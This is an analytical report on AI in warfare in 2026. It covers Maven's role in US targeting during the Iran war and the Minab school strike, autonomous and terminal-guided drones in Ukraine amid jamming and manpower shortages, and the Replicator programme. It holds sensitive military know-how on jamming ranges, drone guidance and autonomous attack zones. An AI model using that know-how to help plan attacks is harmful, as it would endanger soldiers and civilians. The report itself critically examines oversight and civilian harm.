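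## Targeting software in the Iran war of 2026: faster target lists, human approval

The Pentagon's senior review applies to weapons that select their own targets, so it does not cover software that proposes targets for people to approve. American forces have automated that work much further. Their main system, the Maven Smart System, brings intelligence from many sources onto one screen and helps staffs choose targets and match weapons to them. US forces used it when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. The buildings they hit that day included a primary school.

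### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Much of the public record comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026. She described an early trial in Somalia in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software examined each frame of video separately, so it might detect a lorry in one frame and miss it in the next, and its labels flickered on and off. Operators found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software.

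They returned to the software after a contractor helped them adjust it. During one raid it picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. That error rate would rule out a weapon that fired on its own detections, but the software could still be useful to analysts who checked its output, because they can dismiss a false detection in a second or two.

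Google, the first large contractor on Project Maven, left after its employees protested. The data company Palantir built the display that became the Maven Smart System. In 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to pass possible targets to Ukraine. Kraus says the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

### What Maven does at each step

The table follows the kill chain, using descriptions from CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system.

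| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks possible targets in satellite images and drone video with a yellow box | Confirm or reject the label |
| Fix | Shows the object on a map, with other intelligence about the same place | Judge whether the sources agree |
| Track | Updates the map from live feeds | Watch for changes |
| Target | Ranks the available aircraft and missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel, and passes the request up the chain of command | Decide whether the target is lawful and worth hitting, choose the weapon and approve the strike |
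| Engage | Carries the order to the firing unit | Order and launch the attack |
| Assess | Displays new images and stores the damage report | Judge the result |

Recognising objects is only part of what makes Project Maven faster, and much of its speed probably comes from ordinary data handling. The Pentagon's head of AI said the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven in its first years, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Taken literally, those figures mean that automating collection alone could make an analyst about 33 times faster, though Cukor was surely speaking loosely.

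Computer vision speeds up the first step, finding objects in images. Large language models, which came later, let staff question the system in ordinary English. An officer might ask for every missile launcher that has moved near a certain road since Tuesday. During the Iran war, the model was Anthropic's Claude. A former technical head of Maven told Manson that these models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work out possible responses.

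Those answers are harder to check than a yellow box, which an analyst can compare with the vehicle inside it. Checking a pattern drawn from thousands of reports may mean rereading many of them, which uses up the time the model saved.

People still approved the strikes. Manson told Hendrix that the Army described its decision cycle as having people at six points. By 2023 or 2024 computers were replacing them at three of those points and had reduced the person's role at another to supervision, but a commander still made the final decision to strike. Robert Work, who started the project, called software of this kind "autonomy at rest", as opposed to the "autonomy on the move" of a drone that hunts for targets by itself. He thought the steps from identifying a target to pairing it with a weapon could eventually run without people.

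### From 100 targets a day to 5,000

The best-known figures for Maven's speed measure how many targets American forces could handle in a day. According to an official cited by Manson, whose figures AIChief repeats, the number was below 100 before the project, rose to 1,000 with computer vision and the new workflow, and reached as many as 5,000 with language models. CSIS reports the same progression, a tenfold gain from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models, but this is not independent confirmation because CSIS also took the figures from an anonymous official in Manson's book.

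Accounts also differ on what the numbers measure. AIChief describes them as targets struck, while GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes them as targets processed. Targets processed is more plausible, since American forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day in Iran. According to the Washington Free Beacon, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 8 April that they had struck more than 13,000 in 38 days of combat. That is about 340 a day, which fits a CSIS estimate, quoted in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

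On average, then, the forces struck about 7 per cent as many targets as Maven could supposedly process. Something other than Maven's capacity must have limited the rate of strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and missiles, the number of targets worth hitting or the time needed for review. Manson cautions that even the 1,000 strikes of the first day may not have been due to AI, although Central Command has said that AI sometimes reduced the time needed for a task from hours or days to seconds.

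Probasco found that in earlier army exercises, about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Exercises are easier than wars because the organisers know where the targets are and nobody dies if a staff officer picks the wrong one. The Army's next goal was 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

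### Six minutes per target

The value of a person's approval depends partly on how long that person has to check. For example, 50 reviewers each working ten hours a day would have a total of 50 × 10 × 60 = 30,000 minutes a day.

| Targets a day | Review time per target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 hours |
| 340 (the average number struck in Iran) | 88 minutes |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes |
| 5,000 | 6 minutes |

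In six minutes, a reviewer could open the file, look at the latest image, check its date and see what is next to the target. If an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer have to share that time, each gets two minutes. They could read the file but could hardly check whether it is right. Approval can then become a formality, because a person could stop the strike but has no realistic chance of finding a reason to.

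War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, makes the same point by calculating that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This figure assumes that one person makes every decision in turn, on the day of the strikes. But many of the first day's targets were planned in advance, and several people can review different targets at once.

The average rate in Iran does not show that approval had become a formality either. The number of reviewers is not public, but 50 would have had almost an hour and a half per target. Reviewers probably had the least time for "dynamic" targets, which appear during the fighting and may soon move. Caine said there were more than 4,000 of them, according to LatestLY. That averages roughly one every 14 minutes throughout the campaign.

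Officers can approve targets out of habit even when they have time to check them. Manson describes an army targeting officer who distrusted the software at first but was later clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why it had flagged them. He was accepting suggestions, not ordering strikes, but the officers who saw the list next could mistake his approval for proof that someone had checked, much as the Patriot crews near Karbala in 2003 took one another's reports as confirmation.

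War on the Rocks also warns of a "triage trap", in which the software's ranking determines which targets a commander considers. If the software ranks 5,000 candidate targets and the staff examine the top 300, the commander may check all 300 carefully and still know nothing about the other 4,700, which might include a better target or a safer way to get the same result.

The Pentagon replies that its AI "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision", in a statement quoted by NDTV. Manson and others also report that commanders give the orders, but this does not answer the criticism about how much those commanders are able to check. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon could settle much of the argument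 by publishing how long reviewers spent on each target and how many separate sources they used, which Manson says outsiders would need to know.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once belonged to the base.

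Reports of the number of dead differ:

- The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the attack had killed at least 175 people, most of them children.
- PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from an Iranian state broadcaster, gave 168 in July.
- The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reported in September that more than 150 people had died, at least 123 of them children.

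The early figure may have included double counts or people whom rescuers later found alive, but none of these reports explains why the figures differ. According to the Los Angeles Times, even the lowest figure makes this the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found that American forces were responsible. Officials said in September that the full report had been almost complete for several months, but the Pentagon has not released it, so most of what follows relies on officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

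### An old record

The school's grounds were part of the base until 2015, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. Satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated the two by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command used those records to produce the coordinates for the strike, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. An American analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three people told CNN senior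 officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

The missiles appear to have worked properly and hit the building that planners had chosen. Unlike the radar operators on the Vincennes, the planners had years to identify a target that could not move. They misidentified it because they relied on a description that had been accurate in 2015.

Other safeguards were missing too. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to settle the target list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such reviews, which included mapping where civilians lived and worked, had become routine but were not required. The officials could not say whether one would have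 caught the mistake.

### What part the software played

Nobody had updated the database after the school's site changed, and the outdated description went into Maven with the other possible targets. There is no public evidence that AI mistook the school for a military building, and there appears to be none that Claude was involved in choosing the site.

The officials did describe two ways the software may have contributed. Staffs used to spend hours listing proposed targets and working out how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to a few minutes, which left fewer occasions for someone to look at the site and question it. Some people at Central Command also expected Maven to warn them about old or contradictory intelligence, and the investigators do not seem to know why. If the officials are right, these people skipped a check because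 they believed the software was doing it.

Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Even if that is correct, software can work as designed and still contribute to an accident if its users misunderstand what it does. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much. Some staff at Central Command seem to have gone further and relied on Maven for something it had not been built to do.

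The same thing might also have happened without Maven. Planners with no AI and far fewer targets to handle made a similar mistake in 1999. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May and killed three people, because the planners had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved to that address.

Faster lists can still make such accidents more frequent. In a hypothetical example, one record in 500 describes the wrong building. A staff that handles 100 targets a day sees one such record every five days, and if reviewers catch nine in ten, one gets through every 50 days. At 1,000 targets a day, the staff sees two such records daily. If hurried reviewers catch only half, one gets through every day, so ten times as many targets lead to 50 times as many mistaken strikes.

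Better use of software might also have prevented the strike. Online maps labelled the school correctly, and it had a website about its pupils and teachers. Reviewers could have found this in six minutes, so the shortage of time mattered less than the fact that they were apparently relying on the same outdated record. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that a computer could compare every proposed target with public maps and refer any mismatch to a person. If such a check flagged 50 targets in 1,000 and each took 20 minutes to resolve, resolving them all would take about 17 of the 500 hours that the 50 reviewers have in a day.

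After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence on a target for errors and for reasons to disqualify it. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. The risk is that staff will again assume the software catches more than it does.

Supporters of Maven have long said that it would save civilian lives. One member of the team claimed that ten Afghans killed by an American drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the project had not been delayed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of the software in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased after the software was introduced, though other factors, such as more strikes or looser rules, may have caused the increase.

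UN investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the attack on the school was a war crime. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had reached a similar view about the duty to take precautions.

### Keeping the decision

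In terms of Boyd's loop, Central Command automated much of the observing and some of the orienting, but people still made the decisions. An officer who saw a Revolutionary Guard facility on the list could consider whether to hit it that morning, which missile to use and what the political consequences would be. But an officer who trusted the description had no reason to ask whether the building was a school. Human approval did not protect the school because it had already been misidentified on the target list.

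There are still good reasons for people to make the decision. War on the Rocks describes an enemy commander whom a force has correctly identified and may lawfully kill, but who is secretly discussing a ceasefire. Someone has to decide whether killing him is worth the collapse of the talks, and more accurate identification would not help with that. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead.

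The war offers some support for the idea that commanders guard their control over the decision to strike. Within a few years, American forces gave software much of the work of finding and sorting targets, including many more kinds of target than the missiles and radars that earlier automatic weapons attacked, but they did not let it order strikes. Doubts about identification would lead to the same arrangement, however. A staff can use software that is often wrong if people filter its suggestions, as the operators in Somalia did, but a weapon without that filter would need to be right nearly every time.

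Some senior officers do not expect human approval of targets to last. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated", and that adversaries would force the choice.

The results in Iran weaken the argument that speed decides wars. American forces found and struck targets far faster than Iran could respond, and Hegseth and Caine said in April that those forces had destroyed 80 per cent of Iran's air defences and 90 per cent of its fleet and weapons factories. Yet O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Advocates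 of hyperwar could answer that they meant a war between two automated forces, and Iran's forces were not automated. But a much faster decision cycle should have been an even greater advantage against a slower opponent, and after nine months it had not ended the war.

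## Drones in Ukraine: what jamming and manpower shortages changed

During the war with Iran, American staffs chose their targets in headquarters with good communications, but in Ukraine the choice often falls to a pilot near the front, who steers a small drone over a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam. Russia and Ukraine also hunt each other's pilots, and Ukraine is short of soldiers of every kind. Few armed forces have had stronger reasons to automate their weapons. Both armies have quickly automated part of the steering, but people still choose nearly all the targets.

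### When the link breaks

The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. The pilot watches video from its camera and flies it into the target. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands, so the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the commands.

As a drone nears its target, a jammer there has a large advantage over the pilot's transmitter, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 250 metres from the jammer, the jammer is 40 times closer, and its signal arrives 1,600 times stronger if the two transmitters are equally powerful. A small jammer can therefore protect a lorry. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) puts the reach of portable Russian jammers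 at 200 to 300 metres. Russia also jams much wider areas with larger equipment, and Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes nine seconds to cover the last 250 metres to its target. A lorry doing 30 kilometres an hour moves 75 metres in that time, so a drone that loses its link to its operator and holds its course will miss. To hit the lorry, the drone has to follow it by itself.

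If the pilot marks a target before jamming breaks the link, the software only has to follow a shape across the picture. If the link breaks first, the drone must choose a target itself or the flight is wasted. The pilot therefore needs to mark the target from outside the jammer's reach. One homing module that Kyiv Post describes can track stationary targets from up to 500 metres away, but moving ones only from 150 metres. Against a jammer that reaches 250 metres, its pilot could mark a parked lorry in time but not a moving one. Better software now recognises targets from an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, according to CSIS. The longer range helps pilots keep the choice of target, unless the range of jamming grows too.

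Steckler reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine are immune to radio jamming because they are controlled through an optical fibre that unwinds behind them. The pilot can see and steer until impact, so jamming has also encouraged the use of a weapon that keeps a person in full control.

### From finding the way to choosing the target

News reports use "AI drone" for several different abilities. Only free selection takes the choice of target away from a person.

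| Ability | What the software does | What a person still does | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite signals | Works out the drone's position from its camera and its own movement | Chooses the route and the target | Common on long-range drones, harder on small ones that fly low |
| Terminal guidance | Follows an object that the pilot has marked, and steers into it | Finds and chooses the target | Tens of thousands of drones, probably still a minority |
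| Onboard target recognition | Marks possible soldiers or vehicles in the picture | Decides which of them to attack | In service on some drones, usually with a pilot choosing |
| Free selection | Finds a target and attacks it without asking | Sets the area and the type of target | Tests against targets on the ground, and some interceptors that attack other drones |

Long-range drones have the greatest need to navigate through jamming. Ukrainian drones that attack targets deep inside Russia must cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, and their computers compare the camera's view with stored satellite images. But an operator still flew most of the final approach by hand when CSIS studied the Lyutyi, a drone that reportedly made up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian refineries.

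Terminal guidance has spread quickly from a very small base. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it contracted for that year. The following year the software company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance modules, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*. That was enough for about 1 per cent of the 3 million FPV drones reported in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). In July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering another 50,000 drones with terminal guidance, which Germany paid for (Janes, 2026).

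Other companies sell such modules too, so the real share is higher than these contracts suggest. But Ukrainian drone units were flying more than 11,000 missions a day in March, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Plans to Expand Drone Forces to 165,500 by Year-End*. If every mission used up one of the 50,000 new drones, they would be gone in less than five days.

Accounts of whether drones in Ukraine choose their own targets seem to conflict. Semafor reported in June 2026 that drones were increasingly able to do so when jamming cut off the pilot. A Ukrainian study, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (March 2026), describes military AI as still mainly human-in-the-loop. Both can be right, because units may seldom switch on a drone's ability to choose targets.

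Air defence is the main exception. Ukraine designed its Octopus interceptor to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each attack, according to The Cipher Brief. It is an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop. The case for it is much the same as for Phalanx, with the added advantage that a mistake will usually destroy a drone with nobody aboard.

### Fifteen hits in 100, or 75

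CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, which is the best-known figure for the value of this software. The estimate is based on interviews. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were right, but some of those companies sell the equipment, and nobody tested drones with and without the software against the same targets.

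The improvement must also depend on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. If a guidance module raised everyone to 75 per cent, ordinary pilots would be at least five times as successful as before, but the best pilots only one and a half times as successful.

The TFL-1 module, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, guides a drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. It cannot help a drone that crashes or loses its way before then, so a success rate of 75 per cent is possible only where at least three drones in four get that close to a target. This is plausible against small vehicle-mounted jammers but less so where the enemy jams a wide area.

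The developers claim a smaller improvement, two to four times as many hits, and Defence Matters notes that they have published no independent test data. Even a doubling would justify the price, however, so an army can sensibly buy the module without believing CSIS's higher estimate of hits. Steckler puts the cost of The Fourth Law's module at $300, although CSIS gave $50 to $100 a year earlier. Suppose a basic drone costs $400 and hits 15 times in 100, so that each hit costs about $2,670. Adding the $300 module raises the drone's cost to $700. Each hit then costs about $2,330 if the drone hits 30 times in 100, and about $930 if it hits 75 times in 100.

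A drone may also reach its target without destroying it. CSIS found that terminal guidance will probably bring a drone to a tank, but not necessarily to the tank's weakest point. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the pilot chose the right tank. The pilot still makes that choice under terminal guidance, while under free selection the software makes it.

### Wrecks, decoys and captured tanks

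Onboard recognition software compares the camera's picture with patterns learned from earlier pictures. One Ukrainian system, ZIR, can detect infantry, cars, minivans, lorries, artillery and tanks from a kilometre away. Most of this is classification, which does not establish whose tank it is or whether it still works.

Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks, including some captured from each other. Burnt-out tanks remain where they stopped, and both sides put out inflatable tanks and false guns. Suppose a stretch of front contains ten working Russian tanks, 30 wrecks, ten decoys and five Ukrainian tanks. A drone's software recognises the shape of a tank perfectly but cannot tell these groups apart, so it picks one of the 55 at random. It will choose a working Russian tank 18 times in 100. If it reaches 75 per cent of the tanks it chooses, it will hit a working Russian tank about 14 times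 in 100, roughly the success rate of an ordinary pilot with no guidance. It will also hit a Ukrainian tank about seven times in 100.

In this example, letting software choose the target cancels the whole benefit of letting it steer. Real software would choose better than at random, since a wreck may have lost its turret and a thermal camera can show whether an engine is warm. But a pilot also knows things the camera doesn't show, such as that the tank by the barn has been there since last month, or that a Ukrainian unit moved into the wood this morning. A drone with no link to its pilot can use only the information it was given before launch.

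CSIS is inconsistent about decoys. It says AI can identify decoys and camouflage that fool people, but also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition. This is probably because the software does well against decoys that resemble those in its training images and badly against new ones. Ukrainian engineers therefore keep retraining it on recent footage as the Russians change their decoys and camouflage.

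Civilians are harder still to identify, because soldiers near the front often travel in ordinary cars and vans. Software may correctly recognise a minivan but be unable to tell whether it carries ammunition or a family leaving its village. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make all these judgements worse.

A cheap drone also has little room for a better computer. The best recognition models that can run on small onboard computers perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler. Models that can reason about a scene might recognise that the people around the van are loading furniture, but on a drone they run far too slowly for battle. A bigger aircraft could carry more sensors and computing power, but it would cost too much to lose by the thousand.

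### Everything inside the line

Armed forces can avoid much of this difficulty by drawing a boundary around an area, treating everything inside it as hostile, and letting the drone attack whatever it finds. The drone then only needs to detect a person or vehicle, not identify the target. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a test of this kind in June 2026, saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead" (quoted in Wilkins, *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*).

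The CAPTOR mine relied on a similar idea in deep water, where almost nothing but enemy submarines could come near it. Conditions on parts of the front in Ukraine are close to this. Where the fighting has driven out the residents and commanders know where their own troops are, nearly everyone in front of those troops may well be an enemy soldier.

On land, however, who is in an area can change within hours. Small groups of soldiers slip past each other, so there may be no clear line between the two armies. A patrol may return by a different route. Some residents refuse to leave, and others come back for belongings or animals. If commanders lose contact with the drone after launch, they cannot send it updates about these changes.

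Jamming can also make it uncertain whether a drone has crossed the boundary, because it can block satellite positioning as well as the pilot's commands. Suppose the zone begins 500 metres beyond the Ukrainian trenches, and a drone that has flown ten kilometres has a position error of 5 per cent of that distance. The drone may be 500 metres from its computed position, so it could be directly above the trenches when that position is just inside the zone. Matching landmarks can correct the error, but Steckler points out that low-flying drones lack the plentiful satellite images that help higher-flying aircraft.

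The law of war protects soldiers who surrender or whose wounds leave them unable to fight, even inside a perfectly drawn attack zone. Evacuating a wounded Ukrainian soldier takes 24 to 72 hours, according to The Cipher Brief, so injured people can lie in such a zone for days. A pilot watching the video can recognise raised hands or a stretcher and turn away, but a drone programmed to attack everything in the zone would continue its attack.

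### Libya, Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia

Journalists have reported three different incidents as the first time an autonomous weapon killed, or may have killed, a person. The evidence for them varies widely.

The evidence is weakest for the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. A United Nations report suggested that it may have autonomously attacked forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. According to CEPA, a research institute in Washington, the UN's experts could not provide evidence that anyone had used an autonomous mode. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone's software identifies and tracks targets but that an operator must order the attack. One of its engineers said the same in private to Federico Borsari, who wrote the CEPA article. STM has an interest in denying an autonomous attack, and its denial does not prove that none happened. But without wreckage,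 witnesses or software to show that one did, Libya is not a documented case of an autonomous attack.

Kokhanovskyy's test is more plausible, but it rests on his word, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. He told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew towards the front, switched to an AI setting called "Terminator mode" and attacked without further human input. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers (Small Wars Journal, *Line Crossed?*, 2026). Accounts disagree about the date. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test around mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places it during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which would probably mean 2023.

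Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in autonomous weapons. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting. But the test he described would embarrass Ukraine, which supports human control at the UN, and he described it at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. The test was not technically difficult, since the drones only had to find people or vehicles within an area. The drones had cut their own links, however, so somebody would have needed another drone or an observer to see what they hit and count the dead.

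The best evidence comes from the Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage from this and other strikes. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and each contained a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

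The computer on its own proves little, since a drone could use the same computer for navigation or terminal guidance. The missing antenna is stronger evidence, because without one nobody could have marked a target by radio during the flight, but a drone flying to programmed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The crucial evidence is the unencrypted software, which Ukrainian officials said contained terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects the drone was trained to attack, such as propane tanks. Ukraine is at war with Russia and gains from publicising such a weapon. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the published report did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

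Software was therefore probably choosing the final target. But human operators had chosen the petrol station, and the software apparently had to pick an object within it, so the drone was arguably semi-autonomous under the American definitions, like the British Brimstone missiles fired at a column of vehicles in Libya.

The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached the propane tanks, so the software's choice may not have decided who died. The people who sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city had already put civilians in danger, and more accurate recognition of the tanks would not have made the station a lawful target.

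There may be other cases. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) describes a Russian drone that searches for targets without any communications link and has attacked groups of people at markets. The entry is an AI-generated summary of a news article, so it is weak evidence, though enough to justify investigating. There is better evidence that Ukraine is running its own tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them.

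### Fewer soldiers, more pilots

Jamming can force a drone to finish its flight without an operator, and a shortage of soldiers gives Ukraine another reason to automate. When Fedorov took office, he said that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that two million men were avoiding mobilisation. The Cipher Brief reports that front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have, and that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week.

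Ukraine can respond to its manpower shortage by moving people away from danger while still having them make the decisions. In December 2024, its forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. A year later, armed robots held front-line positions for 45 days. People controlled the machines remotely in both operations. Fedorov's immediate aim was to let pilots fly drones from anywhere in the country, although his ultimate goal was full autonomy.

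Besides saving lives, terminal guidance reduces the skill a pilot needs. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective, while CSIS found that people can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day. The pilot still has to find and choose the target and fly the drone near it, but the software handles the final approach, which beginners most often get wrong. A unit that has lost its best pilots can therefore recover much faster.

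Both countries continue to train pilots in large numbers. Steckler writes that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 in 2025, but this figure is probably a mistake. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's announcement, *Scaling up the aviation personnel training system in 2025*, gives the figure as "more than 5,000", as does ArmyInform's *In 2025, the aviation personnel training system was scaled up* (2026).

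The smaller figure may leave out much of the training by manufacturers and units. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* reports that Skyfall's schools alone have trained more than 20,000 operators since 2023, some of them experienced pilots changing to a new drone. Russia aims to train 1.5 million operators by 2030, according to Matlack and Gill's *Teaching Humans in the Loop*. Neither army would plan to train so many people if it expected drones to do without them soon. The plans are also a hedge, and either army could cut them if the software improved.

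### Which mistakes became acceptable

Ukrainian forces tolerate more failure than a peacetime army would. Before 2022 they took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and they can now do it in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that his unit did not worry about new equipment failing in combat: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That attitude is sensible when failure means a $700 drone misses its target, but it would be reckless if failure meant the drone attacked the unit that launched it.

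Need seems to have increased tolerance for wasted drones much more than for attacks on friendly troops. This fits where the two sides have tested drones that choose their own targets. Russia has used them against Zaporizhzhia, a city where there are no Russian troops, and Ukraine has tested its own in Crimea, far behind the Russian lines. A drone that picks the wrong object in these places will not kill the soldiers who launched it. Kokhanovskyy's test near the front is an exception, but those drones apparently had a defined area to attack.

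Air-defence officials in Zaporizhzhia say Russia has been sending these drones at petrol stations and military recruitment centres, so concern for civilians can hardly explain why its army still relies mainly on pilots. The more likely reasons are practical, such as software that wastes drones on wrecks or flies them into walls.

The war has probably done more to weaken militaries' reluctance to give up decisions than to solve target identification. CSIS wrote in early 2025 that Ukrainian forces wanted autonomy in almost everything except the decision to attack, which they intended to leave to people. By 2026 a defence minister had named full autonomy as the goal and acknowledged tests of weapons that choose targets. Pilots readily let a drone steer itself for the last few seconds once they have marked a target.

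Habits and rewards may still lead units to prefer drones piloted over a video link, even where autonomous ones work. Ukraine gives its drone units points for the targets they destroy, and Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports that officials confirmed every hit by video. A drone that attacks in radio silence sends back no video, so a unit would need a second drone overhead to get credit for the hit.

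The invented stretch of front with 55 tanks shows how far need can change a commander's decision. A drone that hits a working Russian tank 14 times in 100 is a poor substitute for one with a pilot and terminal guidance. But a brigade that has just lost most of its pilots may otherwise have to leave its drones unused, and 14 hits are much better than none. The same drones would also hit Ukrainian tanks seven times in 100, however, and the fewer soldiers Ukraine has, the more damaging it is to lose tank crews.

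## The Replicator programme: delays caused by money, industry and habit

While Ukraine was buying millions of drones, the United States tried to buy a few thousand in two years through its Replicator programme and fell well short. Replicator is a useful test of whether automated weapons are scarce for ordinary reasons, such as budgets, factories and military habits. Many of the weapons it bought relied on a person to choose the target, so fear of autonomy can hardly explain why they were late.

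### What Replicator promised and delivered

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator in August 2023. China could build more ships and missiles than the United States, and she wanted to offset this with large numbers of "attritable" systems, cheap enough to lose. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) gives her goal as thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She promised no new bureaucracy and said the Pentagon would not ask for new money for the coming budget year.

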